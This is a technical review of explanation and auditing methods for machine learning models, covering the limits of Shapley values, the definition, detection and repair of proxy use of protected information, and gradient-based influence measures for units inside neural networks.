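Kumar and colleagues also argue that Shapley values don't explain why one thing happened rather than another, which is what people usually want to know. A Shapley explanation compares the model's output for a person with the average output, which may not be an output anyone could receive. In the age and income example, the average is 0.25, but the model only approves or refuses.

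Shapley values also don't show a person what to change to get a higher score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input x, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². Somebody with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so x gets a Shapley value of 2. She might conclude that a higher x would raise her score further, but 2 is the maximum.

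The values are easiest to interpret in a linear model with independent inputs, and they can be uninformative when the model multiplies inputs together. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average 0, each input receives half the output, regardless of the inputs' sizes. For example, inputs of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and each receives 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the larger input raises the output by only 0.01, while adding 0.1 to the smaller one raises it by 1.

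These are good reasons not to give an applicant Shapley values as advice. They are weaker objections to measuring joint influence, because much of the missing information is in the set influences that the Shapley value averages. For the young applicant, the set influences are 0 for each input alone and 1/4 for both together, which shows that changing both could be enough but changing only one would not, whereas the Shapley values of 1/8 for each input don't show this. Replacing her entries with those of a successful applicant would also give her the comparison she wants.

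Whether Shapley values improve people's decisions is a separate, empirical question. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct. In the 2026 experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, no version of the Shapley value reliably improved accuracy, which suggests that the problem remains.

### Credit for irrelevant inputs

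*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an explanation more strictly, as a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the decision and from which no input can be removed without losing that guarantee. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

One of their examples has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. When x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, the output is 0. The values of x1 and x2 guarantee this output, so x3 is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is +1/8. The Shapley values of x1 and x2 are −1/4 and −3/8.

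The irrelevant input, x3, gets credit because the calculation includes cases where x1 is redrawn as 0 and x3 then decides the output. Whether this is an error depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. The model uses x3 for other people, and a measure of joint influence is supposed to consider changes to several inputs. But x3 has no part in the simplest explanation of why this person received a 0.

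Other cases are harder to defend, such as the relevant inputs that Huang and Marques-Silva found to have a Shapley value of 0. A reader would take that value to mean that the model had not used them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can rank above relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that one cause is that the calculation includes sets of inputs that should not count.

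Datta and colleagues had already described the *Deegan-Packel index*, which leaves such sets out. It considers only the minimal sets that can change the outcome and divides the credit for each set equally among its members. In the three-input example, changing x1 alone or x2 alone is enough, so each gets 1/2 and x3 gets 0. The index requires a yes-or-no measure of whether a set can change the outcome, so it ignores how likely the change is. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure that also depends on listing all the minimal sets, and acknowledge it would be difficult to compute for complex models.

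## Use of information through a proxy

A system can infer something about a person that none of its inputs records. Redrawing inputs, singly or in sets, can't reveal this inference, so an auditor has to look for it inside the program. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta and colleagues say that a program has *proxy use* of protected information, such as pregnancy, if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with that information and influences the decision.

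### Four retailers

They develop the definition from four versions of an example in which a retailer chooses adverts for its customers. Suppose half the customers are pregnant, and each customer has recently bought one of four equally popular products. Pregnant customers buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion, and everyone else buys alcohol or camping gear. The retailer shows each customer either an advert for baby products or a different advert.

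With *explicit use*, the retailer takes pregnancy status from its pharmacy's prescription records and shows the baby advert to pregnant customers. With *inferred use*, it has no such records but shows the baby advert to everyone who bought vitamins or lotion, which has the same effect. With *no use*, it shows the baby advert to people who bought vitamins or alcohol. This retailer could have worked out who is pregnant, but its selection is unrelated to pregnancy.

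*Masked use* is an attempt to hide the inference. The retailer works out from customers' purchases who is pregnant. It also knows which customers are highly engaged, meaning that they look at its adverts. Half of all customers are highly engaged, whether or not they are pregnant. The retailer shows the baby advert to pregnant customers and, to hide the pattern, also to customers who are neither pregnant nor highly engaged, since they won't look at it anyway.

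Taken literally, this would not hide the inference completely, because every pregnant customer would get the baby advert but only half of the others would. In the paper's diagram of the program, engagement decides the advert for both groups, in opposite directions. Suppose, then, that the retailer shows the baby advert when the two facts agree: to customers who are pregnant and engaged, and to those who are neither. Half of the pregnant customers get it, and so do half of the others. (The numbers would be the same if the retailer swapped the two adverts.)

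Masked use now looks much like no use from the outside. In both cases, an auditor finds no association between the adverts and pregnancy, and redrawing the purchases changes half of the adverts. But under masked use, only pregnant people actually look at the baby adverts.

An auditor could catch this retailer by checking only the engaged customers, for whom the advert matches pregnancy exactly, but she would have to know to check that group. Datta and colleagues mention a tool by Tramèr and colleagues that searches for such groups. They regard it as complementary to their own method, which looks for the test for vitamins or lotion in the program itself.

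### The definition

A *decomposition* splits a program into two parts. The first computes an intermediate result from the inputs. The second computes the decision from the inputs and that result. Putting the parts back together gives the original program.

Under the strict definition, a program has proxy use if it has a decomposition whose intermediate result can change the decision and is a *perfect proxy* for the protected information, meaning that each can be determined from the other. The particular values don't matter, so a result that is 0 for pregnant customers and 1 for everyone else is still a perfect proxy for pregnancy.

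Real proxies are rarely perfect, and some affect almost no decisions. Datta and colleagues therefore set two thresholds, ε (epsilon) for association and δ (delta) for influence. They measure association with *normalised mutual information*:

association of X and Z = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

X is the intermediate result and Z is the protected information. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is 0 for independent quantities and 1 for perfect proxies.

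Under masked use, the advert a customer got is independent of whether she is pregnant. H(X|Z) and H(Z|X) are both 1 and H(X, Z) is 2, so the association is 1 − 2/2 = 0. By contrast, pregnancy and the result of the test for vitamins or lotion determine each other, so both conditional entropies are 0 and the association is 1.

The influence of the intermediate result is measured in the same way as the influence of an input. Under masked use, replacing a customer's intermediate result with that of a randomly chosen customer changes it half the time. Every such change switches the advert, so the influence is 0.5.

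| Retailer | Test on the customer's records | Association of advert with pregnancy | Association of test with pregnancy | Influence of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | pregnant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inferred use | vitamins or lotion | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No use | vitamins or alcohol | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Masked use | vitamins or lotion | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The associations in real models are much lower, but a low association can still matter. If two yes-or-no facts are each true of half the population, an association of 0.1 means that they are both true or both false for about 75% of people.

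### Association in both directions

A one-way definition, which requires only that the intermediate result predict the protected information, is too broad. Given enough inputs, one can predict almost any protected fact from all of them together, so the definition would count most machine learning models as proxy use. This includes the retailer with no use, because its program reads the purchase record, which is influential and reveals exactly who is pregnant.

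The purchase record is not a perfect proxy, because pregnancy doesn't determine which of the two pregnancy-related products someone bought. The two-way requirement also helps identify which part of the information is the problem. If only the last digit of a postcode is a proxy for race, the definition covers the use of that digit but not every use of the postcode.

The graded version can flag systems that the strict one does not. With four products, the purchase record has an association of 0.5 with pregnancy, and it has an influence of 0.5 on the advert even when the retailer makes no use of information about pregnancy. An auditor who set ε at 0.5 or below would therefore wrongly flag the retailer. The association falls as the record becomes more detailed. With 1,024 equally popular products, half of them bought only by pregnant customers, it would be 0.1. The threshold that separates harmless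 inputs from proxies therefore depends partly on how detailed the inputs are.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A definition that refers to a program's text is awkward, since two programs can behave identically but have different texts. Datta and colleagues justify it by proving that no definition based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable properties:

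- Explicit use: if the protected information is an input and influences the output, the model has proxy use of it.
- Preprocessing: if a model has proxy use, it still does after somebody replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives the same value from the other inputs.
- Dummy: adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- Independence: if the inputs are independent of the protected information, the model doesn't have proxy use of it.

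The proof needs only three yes-or-no quantities. Let pregnancy and engagement be independent, each true of half the customers, and let a third quantity, "mismatch", be 1 when exactly one of them is true. Any two of these quantities are independent of each other. Now take a model that receives mismatch and pregnancy and returns 1 when they differ:

| Pregnant | Engaged | Mismatch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
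| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explicit use property implies that the model has proxy use, because pregnancy is an influential input. The dummy property implies that this remains true if the model also receives engagement as an input but ignores it. The preprocessing property implies that it remains true if the model then calculates mismatch from pregnancy and engagement instead of receiving mismatch as an input.

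But the table shows that the output always equals engagement, so the model now ignores pregnancy. By the dummy property, removing that input should preserve proxy use. The remaining model receives engagement and returns it. Engagement is independent of pregnancy, so by the independence property this model does not have proxy use, which is a contradiction.

The proof works because the two uses of pregnancy cancel out. When mismatch is calculated, the program uses pregnancy to compute it and then again to undo the effect. A definition based only on behaviour cannot distinguish this program from one that never received pregnancy as an input.

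The preprocessing property is the easiest to question, since it is odd to say that a model uses pregnancy when its output could never vary with pregnancy. But the property also expresses the central idea that inferring pregnancy from purchases is no better than reading it from a record. Datta and colleagues keep all four properties by restating them for programs, so that an inference counts as use if it appears in the program's text, even if its effects cancel out.

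This has two drawbacks. The program that computes mismatch and undoes it has proxy use, although it makes the same decisions as a program that uses engagement alone. Rewriting a program can also hide a proxy. The masked retailer could test for vitamins first and, if that fails, for lotion, and then check engagement separately after each test. Every customer would get the same advert as before, but no single expression in the program would match pregnancy, and the two product tests would each have an association of only 0.21.

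The software reduces this problem by treating some rearrangements as equivalent. For instance, it finds a proxy made up of the first and third terms of a sum even if another term comes between them. But it cannot recognise all equivalent programs, and Datta and colleagues assume that whoever runs the system isn't trying to evade the audit.

### Finding proxies

The detection algorithm checks each expression in the program. It calculates the expression's value for everyone in a dataset, how strongly those values are associated with the protected information, and how much the expression influences the decision. It reports every expression that reaches the thresholds for both association and influence. Each reported expression is a *witness*, which shows the auditor where the proxy use occurs.

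For a decision tree, the expressions are the individual tests and the branches below them. For a linear model, they include every possible group of terms, since a proxy might be spread across several inputs. The number of groups doubles with each extra input, so 13 inputs give 8,191 groups and 30 give more than a billion. The algorithm finds every proxy that the definition covers, apart from errors due to limited data. With so many expressions to check, some associations will arise by chance, so the auditor can split the data repeatedly and accept only proxies that recur in the held-out parts.

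Datta and colleagues tried this on the adult dataset, which has about 48,000 records. They imagined a financial company that wants to find people with high incomes without relying on marital status. They removed marital status from the data and trained a decision tree, which used the relationship input as a strong proxy for it. This was unsurprising, since relationship is nearly a more detailed version of marital status.

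They then removed the relationship input as well and retrained the tree. The new tree's decisions had little association with marital status, but it contained another proxy, which tested whether someone was 31 or younger, was of a particular sex and had capital losses of at most $1,882.50. The proxy's association with marital status and its influence on the tree's decisions were both about 0.1. This is good evidence against the common practice of deleting suspicious inputs, because training produced a substitute from inputs that few people would think to delete together.

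### Deciding which uses are acceptable

Not every proxy use is wrong. A lender may reasonably consider income even if income is associated with health. The definition therefore leaves the final decision to what Datta and colleagues call a *normative judgment oracle*, which in practice would be a compliance team with expertise in law, ethics and technology. A program violates use privacy only if the oracle rejects at least one of the program's witnesses.

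*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) applies the same definition to discrimination. American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, the intentional and direct use of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, where a rule produces significantly different outcomes for a protected group. To establish disparate impact, a claimant must also trace the difference in outcomes to an attribute correlated with the characteristic, and business necessity can excuse the use of that attribute. A witness identifies the attribute and measures its effect, so it could help both to trace the difference and to assess business necessity. It could also expose masked use, which leaves no difference in outcomes for a claimant to trace.

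Some exceptions are unrelated to necessity. In the United States, voluntary attributes such as hairstyle do not count as proxies even when they are highly correlated with race. The algorithm cannot derive a rule like this from the data.

In their case studies, the researchers acted as the oracle themselves:

| Purpose of the model | Protected information | Proxy found | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
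| Advertising contraceptives (Indonesian survey, 1987) | religion | low education | potentially concerning |
| Finding students who need help (Portuguese schools) | alcohol use | little study time | acceptable |
| Advertising credit cards to people with student loans | health | number of children | possibly inappropriate |
| Advertising credit cards to existing cardholders | health | income of 33,315 or less | acceptable |
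| Approving consumer credit (Japan, 125 applicants) | gender | joblessness | possibly a business necessity |

The judgement about study time is easy to accept because study time affects a student's grades. The judgements about credit cards are harder to reconcile. Datta and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that income and expenses are directly relevant to creditworthiness. Children add to a family's expenses, so number of children might qualify for the same exception as income. Two reasonable compliance teams could disagree even when a witness shows them exactly what they have to decide.

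The Japanese credit data show how much a summary of the whole model can miss. One of the expert rules supplied with the dataset denied credit to unemployed, unmarried women. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the applications without gender. The tree's decisions had an association of only 0.005 with gender, but the joblessness test at its root had an association of 0.020, which is four times as large, although still small.

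Datta and colleagues also examined *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the New Haven fire department cancelled promotions because too few minority candidates had qualified, and some test-takers sued and won. They wrote the department's promotion rule as a tree, with separate branches for captains and lieutenants, and ran it on the scores of 118 firefighters. The whole tree had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while the two branches had 0.051 and 0.060. They write that no "non-minorities" met the lieutenant criteria, but they must mean minorities, because they then say that passing perfectly predicted non-minority status. They argue that the higher figures for the branches reveal the issue in the case. This is weak evidence, since differences this small could easily be due to chance in a group of 118.

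### Repairing the model

If the oracle rejects a witness, the repair algorithm replaces part of the program with a constant. It tries replacing the witness itself, each expression inside it and, if the witness is a test, the branches that follow it. For each candidate, it picks the constant that keeps the model most accurate, then checks whether the association or the influence of the witness has fallen to the threshold. It keeps the most accurate version that passes, and repeats the process until no rejected proxy remains. The process must end because each replacement makes the program smaller. It doesn't require retraining the model or knowing how it was trained.

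In the masked retailer example, the algorithm could replace the test for vitamins or lotion with "yes". The retailer would then show the baby advert to all engaged customers and nobody else. Pregnancy would no longer affect the adverts, but half of the customers would see a different advert from before.

To test detection and repair together, Datta and colleagues used about 700 records of Portuguese school students. They trained one tree to predict grades and another to predict alcohol use, then inserted the alcohol tree at random positions in the grade tree. The algorithm found the inserted proxy every time, as their completeness theorem guarantees. They repaired the trees with both thresholds at 0.01. The repaired model's agreement with the original fell linearly as the inserted proxy's influence rose. They call this agreement "accuracy", but it doesn't measure how often the predictions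 were correct.

Repair should cause only a limited loss, because the proxy's influence limits how many decisions need to change. Influence is the share of decisions that change when one replaces the intermediate result with a randomly chosen value. If one used the same random value for everybody, the share of changed decisions would on average equal the influence, so the best constant cannot change more decisions than that. Removing a proxy with an influence of 0.05 therefore need not change more than 5% of decisions. Repair sometimes causes no loss, because the software that trained the trees leaves in some unnecessary branches.

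A model can meet the thresholds and still contain a proxy. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the adult dataset without gender, as a bank might do for loan decisions, and found that its first test used relationship. Since "husband" and "wife" are possible values, this test largely encodes gender. The repair algorithm left it in place but reduced its influence by replacing a test of education further down one branch. The repaired tree met the thresholds, but its first test was still close to checking whether the applicant was a husband or wife. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that removing the gender information from the relationship input would have been ideal.

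### Limits of the method

The algorithm considers one expression at a time, apart from groups of terms in sums and similar operations. It can therefore miss a program with many different proxies that together have a strong influence, even though each has a weak one. A broader definition could treat any collection of expressions as a single proxy, but the auditor would have to search far more combinations.

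An auditor also needs the protected information for the people in her dataset. A retailer rarely records pregnancy, so she might have to infer it herself to check whether the retailer is inferring it. Datta and colleagues defend this by arguing that privacy depends on the purpose of an inference as well as on the information. The defence is reasonable for a trusted auditor, but she would still be creating new sensitive records. Errors in her inferences would also weaken the measured associations, so she might miss a real proxy.

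She also needs the program itself. Companies may be unwilling to hand it over, so Datta and colleagues suggest using an internal auditor or a trusted third party. She would also need to choose ε and δ, and the theory doesn't specify correct values for them. Its only guidance is to start with the witnesses that score highest on both.

The method covers decision trees, linear models, random forests and rule lists. One could in principle write a neural network as a program in the same language, but the program would be prohibitively large, and there is little reason to expect a single expression in it to correspond to something like pregnancy.

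### Proxies in language models

A language model making hiring decisions can use a proxy even though it isn't a short program that can be searched for one. In the college experiment by Karvonen and Marks, no input recorded race, so if the models used race, they had to infer it from the college, much as the retailer infers pregnancy from purchases of vitamins and lotion.

Karvonen and Marks's internal edit is close to a repair. They gave every résumé the same value along the race direction. This replaced an intermediate result with a constant and removed most of the gap between the colleges.

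The edit is also more selective than deleting the college line, which would remove anything else the line might convey. How selective the edit is depends on how well the direction isolates race. If texts that signal a Black person also differ from the others in some unrelated way, the direction will partly capture that difference, and the edit will remove it too.

This approach avoids some of the difficulties of the earlier method. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from synthetic texts, so they didn't need to know the race of any real applicant. They also didn't have to find a proxy in a single neuron, because a direction can combine many neurons. But they still needed access to a model's activations, so they could edit only the open-source models. An employer who rents a commercial model through the internet could not normally edit it this way.

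Editing directions in a network also can't guarantee completeness. Datta and colleagues can check every expression in a decision tree, but a layer of a network has infinitely many directions. Karvonen and Marks edited only the directions they had derived for race and gender, and others might carry some of the same information.

Their main measure of success has a similar weakness. A small gap in interview rates means the decisions have little association with the college signal, but the masked retailer's adverts had no association with pregnancy. A model could favour candidates from one group of colleges for some jobs and disfavour them for others, leaving the overall gap near zero. To rule this out, an auditor would need to compare individual decisions before and after changing the signal, as Karvonen and Marks did with Claude 4 Sonnet.

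## The influence of a unit inside a network

Checking every expression for a proxy isn't practical in a neural network, so Leino and colleagues measure the influence of its units instead. They calculate how much the quantity of interest would change per small increase in a unit's activation, and average the result over a set of cases.

### Slice, quantity and distribution

The analyst has to choose where to cut the network, which quantity to explain and which cases to average over. The cut, or *slice*, divides the network into two functions. The function h computes some internal values z from the inputs x, and the function g computes the quantity of interest from those values:

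f(x) = g(h(x))

The cut usually follows a layer, so z is the list of that layer's activations, but any cut that exposes internal values will do. The influence of unit j is then:

influence of unit j = average over cases x from P of ∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x)

P is the distribution of interest, and ∂g/∂zⱼ is the gradient of g with respect to the unit. The slice therefore determines which factors the analyst can measure and what she holds fixed. The other values at the cut stay the same, while everything computed from them can change. If h returns the inputs unchanged, the formula gives the influence of the inputs.

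The quantity of interest determines which question the analyst is asking. With quantitative input influence, it could be a yes-or-no decision or a group's hiring rate. Here it must be a function of a single case, and the function must have a gradient. The analyst uses a score rather than a yes-or-no decision because a small change almost never reverses a decision, so the decision's gradient is 0 nearly everywhere.

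Suppose a network has labelled a photograph "sports car". The obvious quantity is the "sports car" score, but anything that makes the image look like a car may raise it. If she wants to know why the network didn't choose "convertible", she can use the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score. Say that a unit that responds to wheels has an influence of 3 on both scores, while a unit that responds to hard roofs has an influence of 1 on "sports car" and −1 on "convertible". The wheel unit has more influence on the "sports car" score, but its influence on the difference is 0, compared with 2 for the roof unit. (These numbers are invented, but when Leino and colleagues used this difference on a real image network, the most influential unit mostly picked out the car's top.)

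Leino and colleagues use the scores after the *softmax*, a final step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that explanations conventionally use the raw scores. The choice can affect the results. With two classes, the gradient of a class's probability p with respect to its raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Averages of softmax gradients therefore depend mostly on the images that the network classifies with low confidence.

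The distribution of interest determines which inputs the explanation covers. It can be a single image, all images of cats, or every image in a dataset. An explanation for a single image shows why the network classified that image as it did, one for a class shows what usually drives the network's response to that class, and one for a whole dataset shows which units are influential in general.

The measure takes little computation. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) reports that computing all the derivatives of a function takes at most four to six times as much work as evaluating it once. Redrawing units one at a time would instead take at least one more run for each unit.

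### A small network

The following network has two inputs and two units, C and D. ReLU, short for *rectified linear unit*, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

C = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

D = ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

f = 2C − D

Each input is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The quantity of interest is f itself.

If the analyst cuts the network after the ReLUs, z contains the activations C and D. If she cuts before them, z contains the weighted sums c = x1 + x2 − 0.5 and d = x1 − 0.5, and the ReLUs become part of g. The table gives the gradient of f with respect to each value in each case:

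| x1 | x2 | c | d | f | Gradient for C | Gradient for D | Gradient for c | Gradient for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Influence** | | | | | **2** | **−1** | **1.5** | **−0.5** |

The two cuts give different results because they measure different factors. When both inputs are 0, c is −0.5, and raising it slightly has no effect because the ReLU still returns 0. The activation C is also 0, but raising it slightly would raise the output because the rest of the network multiplies C by 2.

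Cutting the network after the ReLUs shows how the rest of the network uses a unit's output. Cutting before them also reflects how often the unit is active. A unit that is almost never active could have a large influence with the first cut and an influence near 0 with the second. Both figures are correct, so an analyst who reports "the influence of the unit" needs to say where she cut the network.

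### Gradients and integrated gradients as special cases

If the distribution of interest is a single case, there is nothing to average, so the influence is the ordinary gradient. The gradient with respect to an image's pixels gives a *saliency map*, an older kind of explanation that shows which pixels a score is most sensitive to.

Another option is to average over a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. This resembles *integrated gradients*, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for inputs. Their formula has an additional factor:

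integrated gradient of input i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient along the line

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows why it helps to average the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at the input is 0. Along the line, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the influence, which is the average gradient, is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an integrated gradient of 1, which is the whole change in output.

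Leino and colleagues therefore say only that the line version of their measure is similar to integrated gradients. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020), a later paper that applies the measure to a language model, multiplies by the distance, which makes the relationship exact.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) also use the line version when they compare the measure with their own in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, also uses the line version. Its "internal influence" function averages a layer's gradients along the line from a baseline, all zeros by default, to the input. The function explains one input relative to a baseline, whereas many of the results in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) come from averages over a class.

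### The axioms

Leino and colleagues prove that their measure is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Three concern the influence of inputs:

- *Linear agreement*: in a linear model, an input's influence is its coefficient. In 3x1 + 5x2, x1 has an influence of 3.
- *Distributional marginality*: if two models have the same gradient for an input in every case that the distribution can produce, the input has the same influence in both. Their gradients elsewhere don't matter.
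- *Distribution linearity*: if a distribution is a mixture of others, its influence is the same mixture of theirs. In the small network, the sum c has an influence of 1 over the two cases where x1 is 0, and 2 over the two where x1 is 1. Over all four, it must have an influence of 1.5.

The other two extend the measure to internal units:

- *Slice invariance*: a unit's influence doesn't depend on what else the cut exposes, as long as the unit computes the same value and the output depends on that value in the same way.
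- *Preprocessing*: suppose one input can always be calculated from the others. If a unit inside the network calculates it instead, the unit has the same influence as the input had.

C can have an influence of 2 and c an influence of 1.5 without violating slice invariance, because C and c are different numbers and the axiom doesn't apply to them. The axiom would apply if the analyst exposed C and x1 instead of C and D. The output would then be 2C − ReLU(x1 − 0.5), and C would still have an influence of 2.

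The preprocessing axiom expresses the same idea as the preprocessing property in the definition of proxy use.

### The uniqueness proof

The proof begins with the influence of an input in a single case. In the small network, when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, raising x1 slightly raises both c and d, so the gradient of f with respect to x1 is 2 − 1 = 1. The linear model 1 × x1 has the same gradient for x1, and by linear agreement x1 has an influence of 1 in that model. Because the distribution contains only this case, distributional marginality implies that x1 must also have an influence of 1 in f.

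The same argument works for any case, so an input's influence in a single case is always its gradient there. Every distribution is a mixture of single cases, so by distribution linearity, an input's influence over a distribution must be the average of these gradients. For x1, the gradients in the four cases are 0, 2, 1 and 1, so its influence is 1. For x2, they are 0, 2, 2 and 2, so its influence is 1.5.

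To extend this result to a unit, Leino and colleagues treat the unit as if it were an extra input. For C, they would consider a model with three inputs:

g′(x1, x2, C) = 2C − ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

In every real case, C can be calculated from x1 and x2. By the preprocessing axiom, a unit that calculates C has the same influence as the input C has in g′. The first part of the proof shows that this influence is the average gradient of g′ with respect to C, which is 2. By slice invariance, the result also holds for the original cut, which exposes C and D. The same steps work for any unit in any network.

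All five axioms are needed to single out the measure, although Leino and colleagues state their second theorem as if slice invariance and preprocessing were enough. A measure that gives every input and unit an influence of 0 satisfies both. The proof also relies on the result for inputs.

The proof is correct with that amendment, but its conclusion adds little to its premises. Linear agreement makes influence a slope, distributional marginality makes only the slopes at the chosen cases matter, and distribution linearity requires averaging them. Whether to accept the measure therefore depends mainly on these three axioms. More generally, the reliability of gradient-based explanations has been contentious, as *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) notes, though researchers still use them widely.

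### Units of measurement

Linear agreement makes a factor's influence depend on the units used to measure it. If a loan score rises by 2 for every $10,000 of income, income has an influence of 2 when measured in tens of thousands of dollars and 0.0002 when measured in dollars. This is a minor problem for inputs, since the analyst knows their units and can put them all on a common scale.

The activations of a ReLU unit have no natural unit of measurement. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule: one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and its constant term by any positive number, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing the network's output for any input. In the small network, multiplying by 10 gives:

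C = ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 5)

f = 0.2C − D

The function f is unchanged, but the influence of C has fallen from 2 to 0.2 while that of D is still −1, so D is now the more influential unit. By choosing different multipliers, one could rank any units with non-zero influence in any order by the magnitude of their influence. Slice invariance doesn't prevent this because the rescaled unit computes a different number.

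Sundararajan and colleagues require that inputs receive the same attributions in any two networks that compute the same function. The average gradient meets this requirement for inputs, but the example shows that it doesn't for internal units.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing unneeded units from networks, describes the same problem with ranking units by the variance of their activations. It avoids this by multiplying the variance by the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights, so that the scaling factors cancel. An analyst can similarly multiply a unit's influence by the standard deviation of its activation, which gives about 1.09 for C and −0.25 for D at any scaling of the units.

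This correction wouldn't satisfy the axioms if she calculated the standard deviation from the distribution of interest, because when that distribution is a single case, the standard deviation is 0 and so every influence would be 0. She could instead fix a scale for each unit in advance, for instance from the training data. If linear agreement then required the influence to equal the coefficient times this scale, the rest of the proof would work as before.

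Experiments by Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the size of the activation matters in practice. For 100 images, they switched off individual filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image, and recorded how far the score for the predicted class fell. The fall correlated at 0.487 with influence (in the line version) and at 0.92 with the gradient multiplied by the activation. As they acknowledge, the comparison favours the product because switching off a filter removes its entire activation. But it suggests that influence alone is a weak guide to what a unit contributes to a particular score.

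The rankings carry some information, since the scales result from training and are not picked to distort them. Leino and colleagues used the rankings with some success in image experiments. But a unit's rank may partly reflect its scale, and comparisons between layers or separately trained networks are especially risky.

### Large changes

Under distributional marginality, influence depends only on gradients. The gradient can be 0 even for an input that matters, as in the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Dhamdhere and colleagues give nearly the same example for a hidden unit.

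Averaging over other cases often helps, because some of them may lie where the function is still rising. In the small network, the average gradients of 1 for x1 and 1.5 for x2 are exactly the average effects of changing each input from 0 to 1. But this is a coincidence that depends on the ReLUs switching on halfway between 0 and 1. Consider instead:

f = 5ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5ReLU(x − 0.6)

This function is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and it rises only between 0.4 and 0.6. If x is always 0 or 1, the function's gradient is 0 at every input, so x has an influence of 0 even though it completely determines the output. Quantitative input influence would give x an influence of 0.5, since redrawing x changes the output half the time.

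Gradients can rule out large effects under stricter conditions. Kucherenko and Iooss review results for models with independent inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

share of the output's variance that involves input i ≤ average squared gradient / (π² × variance of the output)

This share includes the input's effects in combination with other inputs. If the average squared gradient is small enough, the input can't matter much, even when it changes a lot. But the average must cover the inputs' full range, including the steep part of the function above. A distribution of interest consisting of real cases may miss that part.

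### Effects that cancel out

Distribution linearity makes the measure an average, so positive and negative gradients can cancel out. Engineering researchers who study which inputs affect a simulation's output already knew of this problem. Kucherenko and Iooss include the average gradient among the measures they review. Sudret and Mai (2014), in *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions*, warn that cancellation can lead researchers to misinterpret an input's importance.

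The retailer that hid its use of pregnancy is a good example. Suppose its network has a unit p, which is 1 for pregnant customers and 0 for everyone else, and a unit e, which does the same for engaged customers. The score for the baby advert is:

score = (2p − 1)(2e − 1)

The score is 1 when p and e agree and −1 when they don't. The gradient for p is 2 for engaged customers and −2 for the others. Half the customers are engaged, so p's average influence is 0. An auditor who relied on this figure would conclude that the retailer wasn't using pregnancy, although changing p would reverse every decision.

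One remedy is to average the absolute values of the gradients, which gives 2. Engineers use both this and the average squared gradient, which Kucherenko and Iooss consider the most useful of the measures in their review.

The uniqueness proof favours the signed average over these alternatives only because of the choice of the first axiom, linear agreement. If that axiom defined influence as the absolute value of the coefficient, the same proof would show that the average absolute gradient is the only acceptable measure, and if it used the square, the result would be the average squared gradient.

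The sign is still useful because, unlike an absolute value, it shows whether a unit raises or lowers a score on average. An analyst who reports both the signed and absolute averages can see the direction of the effect and whether much of it has cancelled out. Reporting both takes almost no extra computation, because they use the same gradients.

### Why only points in the distribution count

Leino and colleagues restrict distributional marginality to cases in the distribution of interest because a deep network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is unpredictable. Two networks might respond identically to every real photograph but differently to random noise, and an explanation of how they classify photographs shouldn't depend on their responses to noise. The restriction is a reasonable response to the objection that redrawing inputs independently creates unrealistic cases.

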